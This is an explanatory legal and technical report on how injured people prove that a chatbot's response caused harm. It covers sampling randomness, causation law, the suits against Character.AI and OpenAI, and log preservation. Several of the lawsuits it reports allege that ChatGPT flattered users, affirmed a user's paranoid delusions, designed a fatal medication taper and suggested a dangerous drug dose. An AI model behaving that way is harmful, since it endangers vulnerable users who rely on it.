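# Proving that an AI model's response caused an injury

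## How a model's response can lead to an injury, and what must be proved

When someone is harmed after using an AI chatbot, a court, regulator or investigator may have to decide whether something the chatbot wrote caused the harm. This is difficult because the chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and because the company may have changed or withdrawn the software before anyone investigates.

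A chatbot is a program that simulates human conversation. Early chatbots such as ELIZA, which dates from 1966, followed rules. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords to scripted replies, so anyone with the code could trace a sentence to the rule that produced it. Current chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which compose new text for each user, and no line of code corresponds to a given sentence. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, lists psychological distress and deaths among the harms linked to chatbots. It also cautions that much of the knowledge about their effects comes from short-term studies or from the companies. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over some of the deaths.

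### From a question to text on a screen

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in the context, which is everything the model receives before it responds, and calculates a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

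The user supplies only part of the context. The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that a system prompt, a block of instructions the user does not normally see, comes before whatever the user types. The system prompt for one of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4, ran to 1,700 words and included a line about not encouraging self-destructive behavior. The context also includes earlier messages, any memories the service has stored about the user, and any documents it has just looked up (Google's Gemini, for example, draws on Google Search). A screenshot of a conversation therefore shows what the person read, but not the model's full context.

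Chance comes in when the software picks the token. It could always take the most probable one, and then the same model with the same context would in principle produce the same text every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that text made this way is generic and repetitive, so developers usually prefer sampling: the software draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. The model first gives each token a score, *u*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

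probability of token *i* = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(*u*ⱼ/τ) over all tokens *j*

where τ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token, and a high one spreads it out.

Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with only four possible tokens. The table applies their numbers to an invented case in which a man asks a chatbot whether he can safely take two painkillers together, and the safe answer is no.

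| First token of the response | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1.2 | 44% | 59% | 95% |
| Ask (as in "Ask a pharmacist") | 0.9 | 33% | 32% | 5% |
| That (as in "That depends") | 0.1 | 15% | 7% | about 0% |
| Yes | −0.5 | 8% | 2% | about 0% |

At temperature 1, if a hundred people send this question with an identical context, about eight will get a response that begins with "Yes". Someone who repeats the question afterwards to check will probably get a different opening. Two runs begin with the same token only about a third of the time (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² ≈ 0.33). Each later draw depends on the text so far, so a response that opens with "Yes" is likely to go on to justify it. Real models choose among many thousands of tokens and make hundreds of draws in a single response.

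In its developer documentation, Microsoft calls chat responses nondeterministic and demonstrates this by sending the same request three times. The wording of a prompt can also affect the response. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, cite research in which models behaved differently when testers repeated a prompt, paraphrased it without changing its meaning, or added distracting material to the context.

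Many services run filters, which are separate programs that check the user's message or the model's text and can block it, replace it or add the number of a crisis line. An injured person may therefore have read something other than what the model produced, and a dangerous response may reach the screen because a filter failed.

The word "model" is therefore too loose for an investigation. Training produces a fixed set of numbers, the weights, which determine the scores. A version is one such set of weights together with the settings and filters that the company deployed with it on a given date. In the painkiller example, an engineer who lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5 creates a new version without changing the weights, and cuts the share of "Yes" openings from 8% to 2%. Companies also withdraw whole models. OpenAI tells developers that it regularly retires older models, and it gave users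 about two weeks' notice before withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2026).

### What a claimant must prove

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets an injured person, the claimant, recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. American courts have begun to hear the first tort suits about chatbots, mostly on theories of negligence and product liability.

Negligence concerns careless conduct. Hylton (2016), in *Factual Causation*, divides a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and damages, and divides causation into factual and proximate (or legal) causation. In the painkiller case, the man would have to show that the developer owed him a duty to take reasonable care, that it breached the duty (by skipping safety tests on medical questions, for example), that the breach in fact led to his injury, that the injury was of a kind the law holds the developer responsible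 for, and that he suffered actual damage. According to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, but it covers purely emotional or financial loss only in narrow circumstances. A user who suffers severe distress because of a chatbot, but no bodily injury, may therefore have no negligence claim.

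In a product liability claim, the claimant must prove that the product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. In principle, how careful the developer was does not matter, though Gabison and Xian observe that courts often judge a design by comparing it with available alternatives, which makes the inquiry similar to one for negligence.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. Many have confined the term to tangible goods, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) explains, while some recent decisions have extended it to mass-marketed software when the alleged harm comes from design features the developer controls. As of August 2026, the health-related AI suits in that survey, including those over a character chatbot, had produced no findings on the merits. For now, guidance on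 how courts handle causation comes mainly from older cases on other subjects.

### The but-for test

Both theories require factual causation. The usual test is whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024), a standard Massachusetts jury instruction, explains this test using general tort law. The negligence must have been necessary for the harm to occur, and the defendant is not liable if the harm would have occurred anyway. If the man had swallowed both painkillers before he read the response, then even if the response was bad, it would fail the test.

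A but-for cause does not have to be the only cause or the largest one. If the man's weak liver, a pharmacist's silence and the chatbot's "Yes" were all necessary to the injury, each was a factual cause of it. The fact that an injured person was already ill or distressed therefore does not by itself rule out the chatbot as a cause.

The but-for test fails in one rare situation. Two campers each leave a fire burning, and the fires merge and destroy a lodge that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire was necessary, so a strict but-for test would excuse both campers. Massachusetts juries may still treat each camper's negligence as a cause.

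California courts, where families have filed many of the suits against OpenAI, use a different test, which asks whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the injury. The change came in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a 12-year-old who could not swim and drowned on a lake outing with a friend's family. The jury found the defendants negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of the death. Chief Justice Lucas concluded that the instruction had probably misled the jurors, citing an experiment in which 23% of the people who heard the phrase misunderstood it, some of them taking it to mean "approximate cause". The court said that the substantial-factor test includes the but-for test and leads to the same result in the great majority of cases. The difference in wording is therefore unlikely to decide many chatbot cases, except where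 two causes operated together and each was sufficient to produce the injury.

### Legal cause and foreseeability

If factual causation were enough, people would be liable for remote and bizarre consequences, so the law adds a limit. In Massachusetts, the harm must have been reasonably foreseeable to someone in the defendant's position at the time of the negligence.

Sampling seems to make the foreseeability requirement hard to satisfy. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that a developer cannot predict which particular false statement a model will produce in response to a new question, so foreseeability becomes close to a fiction that courts apply after the event. The usual reply is to describe the risk more generally. A developer may foresee that its model will sometimes give dangerous medical advice, even if it cannot foresee the exact sentence. *Acting with AI* accepts that this helps to establish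 a duty of care, but objects that it leaves open how to divide the fault among the parties who contributed to the outcome.

The reply looks stronger on the narrower question of whether a claim fails because the harm was not foreseeable. Massachusetts judges tell juries that the claimant need not show that the defendant foresaw exactly how the harm would occur. Ramakrishnan also searched for cases in which a developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers had argued instead that they took reasonable precautions.

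Foreseeability can depend more on when the developer made its decision than on the randomness of the model's output. Liz Och, a litigator interviewed in Law Week Colorado's *Courts consider*, pictures a jury in 2030 trying to work out what was foreseeable in 2026. Those jurors will know of many risks that developers were only beginning to notice in 2026, and they will have to set that knowledge aside.

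### The standard of proof

In American civil cases, a claimant usually has to prove each of these points by a preponderance of the evidence, not with certainty. The Idaho Supreme Court's standard jury instruction *IDJI 1.20.1* defines this as persuasion that a proposition is "more probably true than not true", which means a probability above 50%. The claimant ordinarily has the burden of proof, so the claimant loses if the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced.

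### The chain from response to injury

Put together, the technology and the law yield a chain of five links, each with its own kind of evidence.

1. The chatbot gave this response. The company's log of the conversation bears on this, as do screenshots, the user's device and any copy of the chat history that the user or the family exported.
2. A particular version gave it. The relevant evidence is the version identifier and time stamp in the log, along with the company's deployment records for the weights, settings and filters in use that day. The full context belongs with them, since the same version responds differently to different input.
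3. A fault caused the response or made it likelier. Internal test results, records of design decisions and earlier complaints bear on whether there was a fault. Re-runs of the model with and without the suspected fault bear on what difference it made.
4. The person acted on the response, or it affected the person in some other way. Investigators look at later messages, searches and purchases, at the timing of events, and at what family, friends and doctors observed before and after.
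5. The injury followed from that act or effect. Medical records, toxicology and autopsy reports belong here, together with research on whether exposure of this kind can produce an injury of this kind.

In negligence, the claimant must link the developer's fault to the model's response, as well as the response to the injury. People ask only about the second link in everyday talk about blame. The faulty aspect of the developer's conduct, and not just its decision to offer a chatbot, must have caused the injury, a requirement that legal scholars call tortious-aspect causation. If the developer's fault was a lack of testing, Ramakrishnan explains, the claimant must show that more testing would have prevented the injury, for example because the developer would have added safeguards or held the model back.

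Each of the five links can be probable even when the whole chain is improbable. Suppose a juror puts the probability of each link at 80% and treats the five as independent. The probability that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Idaho's wording requires each proposition, taken singly, to be more probable than not, so the juror could still find for the claimant, but the lower figure should trouble an investigator who wants to know what happened. If a complete log puts both the response and the version beyond dispute, three uncertain links remain, and the probability that all of them hold is 0.8³, or about 51%.

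## One response, a whole conversation or the product's design: what is alleged to be the cause

Anyone who sues over a chatbot has to say what about it caused the injury. The alleged cause may be one response, a pattern that built up over months of conversation, or a decision about the product's design. Each requires different evidence, and the randomness of the model's output affects each differently. Many claimants allege more than one.

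### Three candidate causes

The simplest alleged cause is a single response. In 2026 the parents of a Chinese national with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California over her death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. To prove a claim like this, a family would need the text of the schedule and evidence that the patient followed it, such as pharmacy records, leftover pills or blood tests. They would also need medical evidence that she would probably have lived if she had stayed on the drug.

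Random variation in a model's answers matters much more to these questions when the log is missing. If the log survives, it makes no difference to this patient's case that the same model might have told the next patient to call a neurologist. Without the log, an investigator may have to put the question to the model again. If the model gives a dangerous answer 8% of the time, an investigator who asks ten times has a 43% chance of seeing only safe answers.

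Other claimants blame a pattern of responses. In August 2025 a Connecticut man, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that her heirs sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. The law firm Hagens Berman's account of the case describes hundreds of hours of conversation in which GPT-4o repeatedly affirmed his beliefs. In a case like this, no single response needs to have been dangerous. The claimant needs the complete chat history, because either side can pick out screenshots that suit it, and evidence of what the user believed before the conversations began. If the user voiced each suspicion first and the chatbot agreed, the chatbot may have strengthened his beliefs or only failed to change them.

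Luck does not necessarily average out over a long conversation, because each response becomes part of the context for the next. Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's delusion in 30% of its responses. If the responses were independent, the average user would get 150 endorsements over 500 responses, and about 95% of users would get between 130 and 170. An urn gives a rough idea of how dependence changes this. It starts with three balls marked "endorse" and seven marked "challenge". Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same kind, and repeats this 500 times. The average is still 150 endorsements, but the 95% range now runs from about 40 to 300. Real chatbots may behave less erratically than the urn, but two people with the same delusion and the same model version could still end up in very different conversations because of chance differences in a few early responses.

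A design choice is a decision the developer makes for all users, or for large groups of them, such as training a model in a way that makes it flatter people or letting it remember personal details between conversations. A developer may also choose not to build something. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, say that OpenAI could have identified and stopped his dangerous conversations. They point out that the company already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

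The evidence for a design claim includes internal documents, safety tests and experiments that compare the model with and without the feature. Random variation is not much of an obstacle to those experiments, because engineers can measure a shift in probabilities, such as a tendency to flatter, over thousands of runs without knowing what any particular user saw. It is harder to connect the average result to one person's injury.

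### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Most of the suits over deaths and delusions rely heavily on claims about the product's design, and a 2025 ruling in Florida helps explain why. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had been using the company's app, Character.AI, to talk with invented characters. Garcia alleged that the company had designed the app to manipulate users with disturbingly realistic experiences.

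The company asked the court to dismiss the design claim, arguing among other things that software is not a tangible good. Judge Conway refused on May 21, 2025. She observed that some of Garcia's allegations concerned content, such as the characters' remarks about suicide, while others concerned design choices, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She reasoned that the harmful interactions were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

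That last sentence is not a finding on causation. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) noted in the order that it was taking Garcia's facts as true, as courts do at this stage. At trial she would have had to prove that her son would probably not have died without the defects.

In January 2026, before the case got that far, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. *Garcia* therefore supports the view that a design claim against a chatbot company can go forward, but it provides no evidence about whether the chatbot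 caused the death.

### The *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*

The largest group of suits is in San Francisco. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431, and paused them until a coordination judge took over. In California, coordination lets one judge manage lawsuits from different counties that raise common questions, though the cases may still go to trial separately.

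Eight of the twelve were in the original petition. Five of those concern deaths, and three concern people who survived what their lawyers call AI-related delusional disorder, two of them with suicidal thoughts. All eight allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and failed to warn of the risks, under both strict product liability and negligence. They also allege unfair business practices. Four of the families allege that OpenAI broke a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The lawyers object to a memory that accumulates intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened flattery, a tendency to prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability.

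In arguing for coordination, the lawyers told the Superior Court of California that all eight cases involve the same version of the product, GPT-4o, and harms from April 2025 onward. The shared name does not prove that the version was the same. GPT-4o was on the market from May 2024 to February 2026, and OpenAI may have changed its settings or filters in that time. Two people who used GPT-4o in different months may have used different versions, and a test of one would then be weaker evidence about the other.

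At a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers said the roughly two dozen suits could become 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Swift expects the litigation to last years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The February and August orders deal with managing the litigation and do not decide anything about causation. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits, and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

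In an April 2026 procedural ruling, a federal judge rejected the argument that a related suit brought for Soelberg's estate should be dismissed because the family had also sued in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

One of the newer San Francisco suits alleges all three causes. Charbel Habib's son Mathias, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), the nonprofit that represents the family, says that months of philosophical conversation with ChatGPT convinced the boy that life was suffering. The family blames a design built to maximize engagement. They also point to particular moments, including one when he told ChatGPT he was thinking of suicide and it did not end the conversation.

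Mathias's father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. That count is hard to interpret without a comparison to other conversations about Stoic philosophy, which might use those words often, and Mathias had mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. It also matters who introduced the words, and the family says that ChatGPT raised existential ideas unprompted. Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March 2026, after OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, so evidence about GPT-4o's design may reveal little about the model he was using by then.

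In its first formal response to these suits, in the Raine case, OpenAI denied that its technology had caused the death, called ChatGPT a service, and argued that barring it from discussing self-harm, as the parents demanded, would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* also quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor who thinks these defenses have merit and that isolating a single cause of such complex psychological harm is impossible in most cases. Claimants can pass the but-for test without showing a single cause, but a complicated psychological history makes this harder.

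### Suits over medical advice

In suits over physical illness, the particular responses matter more. The epilepsy case depends on whether the patient followed a particular schedule. In another 2026 suit, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs (summarized in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Causation is harder for him to prove than for the epilepsy patient's family, because his claim concerns something he did not do. He would need to show when he would otherwise have seen a doctor, and that treatment then would have prevented the embolism or made it less severe.

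Claimants like these can point to specific words and, often, a known biological mechanism, but they may find it harder to identify the defect. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that chatbots may not fit the usual analysis of design defects, because no line of code corresponds to a given response. The law requires the faulty part of the company's conduct to have caused the harm, but a family with a complete log of the tapering schedule could still be unable to say which decision at OpenAI led to it.

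Perhaps for this reason, some claimants compare the chatbot to a professional. The epilepsy patient's parents allege that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, describes a similar approach in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, where an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practiced law. This comparison keeps attention on the advice and makes its exact wording more important.

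The case of Sam Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose in May 2025, falls between the medical suits and the design suits. ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs, but over many months it became willing to discuss doses. On his last night, he had been drinking and had already taken a large amount of kratom, a herbal supplement, when he asked whether Xanax would help his nausea. According to The Star, ChatGPT warned that the mixture might be unsafe but still suggested a dose. His family alleges in their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), that the chatbot "actively recommended" the combination. A jury would need the full exchange to choose between those descriptions. The family also pleads a design defect, arguing that OpenAI rushed out a model that endorsed users' bad ideas.

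### Can a design claim do without particular responses?

A design claim appeals to a claimant with an incomplete log because it seems to remove the need to prove what the chatbot wrote on a given night. The argument is that a design defect exists before any conversation begins and raises the risk of harm through many possible responses, any of which might be enough to cause the injury. On this view, the claimant has to show that the defect caused the injury but does not have to identify which response did, just as a smoker with lung cancer does not have to identify the cigarette responsible.

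Suppose jurors think there is an 80% chance that one of ten responses triggered a user's crisis, but they cannot tell which, so each has an 8% chance. A claimant who has to identify the response will lose, because no single response comes close to 50%. If the same design fault produced all ten, a claimant who blames the fault can rely on the full 80%.

But unlike cigarettes of one brand, which are nearly identical, a chatbot's responses vary. Flattery can affect a user only through the text on the screen, so it can have caused an injury only if the user received responses that a less flattering model would not have given, and those responses made a difference. Someone may have used a flattering model mostly for homework and received sober answers on the subject related to the injury. The claimant therefore needs enough of the conversation to show the flattery, but does not have to single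 out one response. Even Garcia, whose case became the model for design claims, had screenshots of what the character wrote to her son, including a declaration of love, as the ABA Journal reports.

How much of the conversation a claimant needs depends on the fault alleged.

| Alleged fault | What would have been different without it | What the claimant needs to show about the responses |
|---|---|---|
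| Flattery | The wording of many responses | That flattering responses reached this user on the subject that mattered, and affected the outcome |
| Memory | The context for later conversations | That responses drew on stored details, and that this made them more harmful |
| No cut-off | Everything after the point where the conversation should have stopped | That the conversation reached that point, and that what followed contributed to the injury |
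| No warning or age check | Possibly all of the person's use | That using the chatbot at all contributed to the injury |

The argument for ignoring particular responses is therefore weakest for flattery and strongest for a missing warning or age check. Habib says that his son would not have used ChatGPT had he known there was a risk. A jury would have to decide how much weight to give a grieving father's view of what his 15-year-old would have done. If it believed him, it would not have to separate the harmful responses from the harmless ones, because with a warning his son would have received no responses at all. It would still have to decide whether the conversations contributed to the death.

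Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes their main charge as false claims of safety. Because that charge concerns what OpenAI told the public, the states have less need to reconstruct any one user's conversation.

An injured person does not have that option. Under *Garcia*, a product claim is safest when it concerns the app and not the ideas expressed in it, but the claimant has to point to the app's words to prove causation. The more heavily the claimant relies on those words, the more easily the company can argue that the suit is really about speech. The claimant should probably use the responses as evidence that the design fault reached this user, and keep the claim itself about the design.

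## Conversation logs: what they must contain and how long they should be kept

Whichever cause a claimant alleges, someone has to establish what the chatbot wrote and the system's state at the time. The log is the best evidence, but the company usually holds it and may delete it before anyone connects the injury with the chatbot.

### What a log should contain

The man who asked whether he could combine two painkillers read a response beginning with "Yes". A transcript would prove that he received bad advice, but it would not show whether the model had a stored memory that he had taken the combination before, whether it had drawn on an unreliable website, or whether an engineer had raised the sampling temperature that morning. An investigator needs these facts to work out which version answered and what went wrong.

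The table lists the fields a full log needs, and what screenshots and the chat histories that users can download typically contain.

| Field | What it helps to settle | Screenshot | User's export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages and uploaded files | What the model was responding to | In part | Usually |
| Hidden instructions | Whether the company steered the model toward or away from this response | No | No |
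| Memory supplied to the model | Whether stored details shaped the response | No | Rarely |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the error came from an outside source | Sometimes a link | Sometimes a link |
| Version identifier | Which weights, settings and filters were in use | At most a product name | Often a product name |
| Sampling settings | How much chance affected the wording | No | No |
| Filter decisions | Whether a filter flagged, blocked or replaced anything | Only the visible result | Rarely |
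| Time | Whether the response came before the act | Sometimes | Usually |
| Text displayed | What the person could have read | Yes | Usually, but not text that a filter removed |

Memories and web pages can change, so the log must contain a copy of what the model received, not a link to it. The log must also identify the exact model version, which a product name such as GPT-4o does not do. Some services show text as the model produces it and remove it if a filter then flags it, so the log should record both the model's original text and what appeared on the screen.

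The company could also store the probability the model gave to each token it produced. An investigator would then know, for example, that the model had given "Yes" a probability of 8%, without having to run the model again.

The company's server records when it sent the text, and the man's phone may show when he opened the app. Together, these times can help establish whether he read the response before he swallowed the pills.

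Even a complete log is of limited use if nobody can interpret it. According to News Plaintiffs (2026), a brief by the newspapers suing OpenAI in a copyright case discussed below, OpenAI's lawyers wrote in March 2025 that the company had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs. A model's developer may also not have the whole record. If a pharmacy builds an app on the developer's model, the pharmacy may be the only one that knows what the app displayed. According to the same brief, OpenAI says it does not possess or control the logs from ChatGPT's enterprise version.

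### Proving that a record is genuine

Anyone can change the words on a web page in a browser and then take a screenshot. A genuine screenshot can also mislead if it leaves out an earlier message in which the user told the chatbot to play a reckless doctor.

American federal courts set a low threshold for admitting conversation records. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the party offering a record needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. A relative might testify that they saw the conversation on the user's phone, or a forensic examiner might extract it from the device. The other side can still argue to the jury that the record is fake.

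Rule 902 lets a qualified person certify in writing, instead of testifying in court, that a company's logging system produces accurate records. It also allows a certified copy of the logs that has been checked with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing "No" to "Yes" in the file would produce a different string, so matching hashes show that two files are identical.

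A hash cannot show that the original log was complete. If the company's software never recorded the memories it gave the model, the hash will still match. The company also has the most to lose from what its log contains. An investigator should therefore compare the log with the records on the user's device, because both sides will find it hard to dispute the details on which the two agree.

### When a party loses the evidence

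Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies only if the party should have preserved the data for litigation, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to protect it, and cannot restore or replace it from another source.

The court's options then depend on the harm and on the party's state of mind. If the loss prejudices the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as barring the company from relying on what remains of the data. The judge may presume that the lost data was unfavorable, tell jurors that they may or must presume it, dismiss the case, or enter judgment against the party only after finding that the party acted with intent to deprive the other side of the data, and even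 gross negligence does not meet that standard. The News Plaintiffs cite a 2025 appeals court decision, *Hoffer v. Tellone*, which held that a preponderance of the evidence is enough to prove this intent.

The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party knows of litigation or should expect it, and Rule 37(e) does not require companies to keep logs before then. If routine deletion erases a conversation a month after the user's death, before anyone has complained, the company has probably not committed spoliation. A family that suspects a chatbot contributed to the death should therefore write to the company at once, identifying the account and the dates and asking it to keep the conversation text, memories, hidden instructions and version records. The family must also keep its own evidence, including the user's phone.

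The presumption also covers only part of a claimant's case. Jurors may presume that a missing log contained dangerous advice about painkillers, but they still need some reason to believe that the man followed it.

Most of the suits over deaths and delusions are in a California state court, where Rule 37(e) does not apply. California's standard jury instruction lets jurors decide that evidence was unfavorable to a party that intentionally concealed or destroyed it. The state's procedural code generally protects a party that loses electronic data through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system from sanctions, but the duty to preserve evidence still applies.

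### The OpenAI copyright dispute

The most thorough test of these rules on chatbot logs comes from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organizations followed. The plaintiffs wanted to use ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles.

In January 2025, the news organizations suing OpenAI asked the federal court in Manhattan to make the company stop deleting logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users had chosen to delete these chats and that "numerous privacy laws and regulations" provided for such deletion.

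In an *Order* of May 13, 2025, Judge Wang found that OpenAI still had not told her whether it would take such steps without a court order. She directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even if users asked for the deletion or privacy laws required it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the deleted chats would add nothing to the tens of billions it had kept. Her second *Order* (2025), dated May 16, left the directive in place. She had earlier imagined a user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If such users delete more of their chats than others do, the surviving chats will understate the copying.

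The effect could be large. Suppose users delete a tenth of all conversations, and copying occurs in 20 per million of those but only 1 per million of the rest. The true rate is 2.9 per million, but a sample of the surviving conversations would give a rate of about 1 per million. On June 26 the district judge, Sidney Stein, also refused to lift the order. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

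The parties then negotiated an end to the order. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9, ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted logs as of September 26. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue saving logs from accounts linked to listed website domains. The agreement did not change the duties under Rule 37(e).

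If OpenAI complied with this arrangement, it should still have copies of chats that American users deleted between mid-May and late September 2025, which could matter in injury cases. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother that August, so his last conversations might survive even if he deleted them. His mother's heirs would probably still need a court to grant them access.

#### The 20-million-conversation sample

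Meanwhile the parties disagreed about how many logs OpenAI should hand over. The publishers first asked for 1.4 billion, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, and later for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, but then resisted producing the whole sample and proposed searching it on the publishers' behalf. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. OpenAI (2025) filed objections with Judge Stein in December, and he rejected them in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as writing that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. She had relied on the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting who could see the data.

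OpenAI delivered the sample while its objections were pending, with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly 950 per conversation. At a hearing in January 2026, Wang called the data "unusable", according to the transcript the News Plaintiffs quoted. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions a week later.

The news organizations also argued that month that OpenAI had failed to maintain its logs properly, Lidgett (2026) reported in *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter to block copied text, but put off deciding whether to impose sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

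#### The sanctions motion

On July 9, 2026, the news organizations filed a much broader motion. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them. They also allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order, and so had to replace more than a million of those chosen for the sample. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The motion puts the total at 10% of the sample, but these figures add up to about 9%.

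The News Plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI hid its ability to search logs, including a set of 78 million conversations from which it had already removed identifying details. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample of 20 million, to find that the logs show "substantial and systematic" copying, and to tell the jury so.

Wang had already found that lawyers' objections "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning of OpenAI's witness on these subjects. On the deletions, she had described compliance with her order as "an ongoing issue", which is not a finding that OpenAI violated it. After receiving the motion, she told the parties to propose a schedule for their responses by July 17 (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026).

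An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade the privacy of people unconnected to the case, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its August response, OpenAI accused the news organizations of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent millions of dollars producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the sanctions motion treats routine practices in a large case as misconduct.

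In October OpenAI was still relying on the sample. Its expert had found 24 word-for-word outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). When copying is this rare, even a modest loss of data can matter. Nobody has shown that the roughly 1.7 million replaced conversations contained copying at the invented rate of 20 per million used above, but if they did, they would have held about 34 instances, more than the expert found in the whole sample.

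*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in mid-November Judge Stein had not yet decided whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. No ruling on the July sanctions motion had appeared by then.

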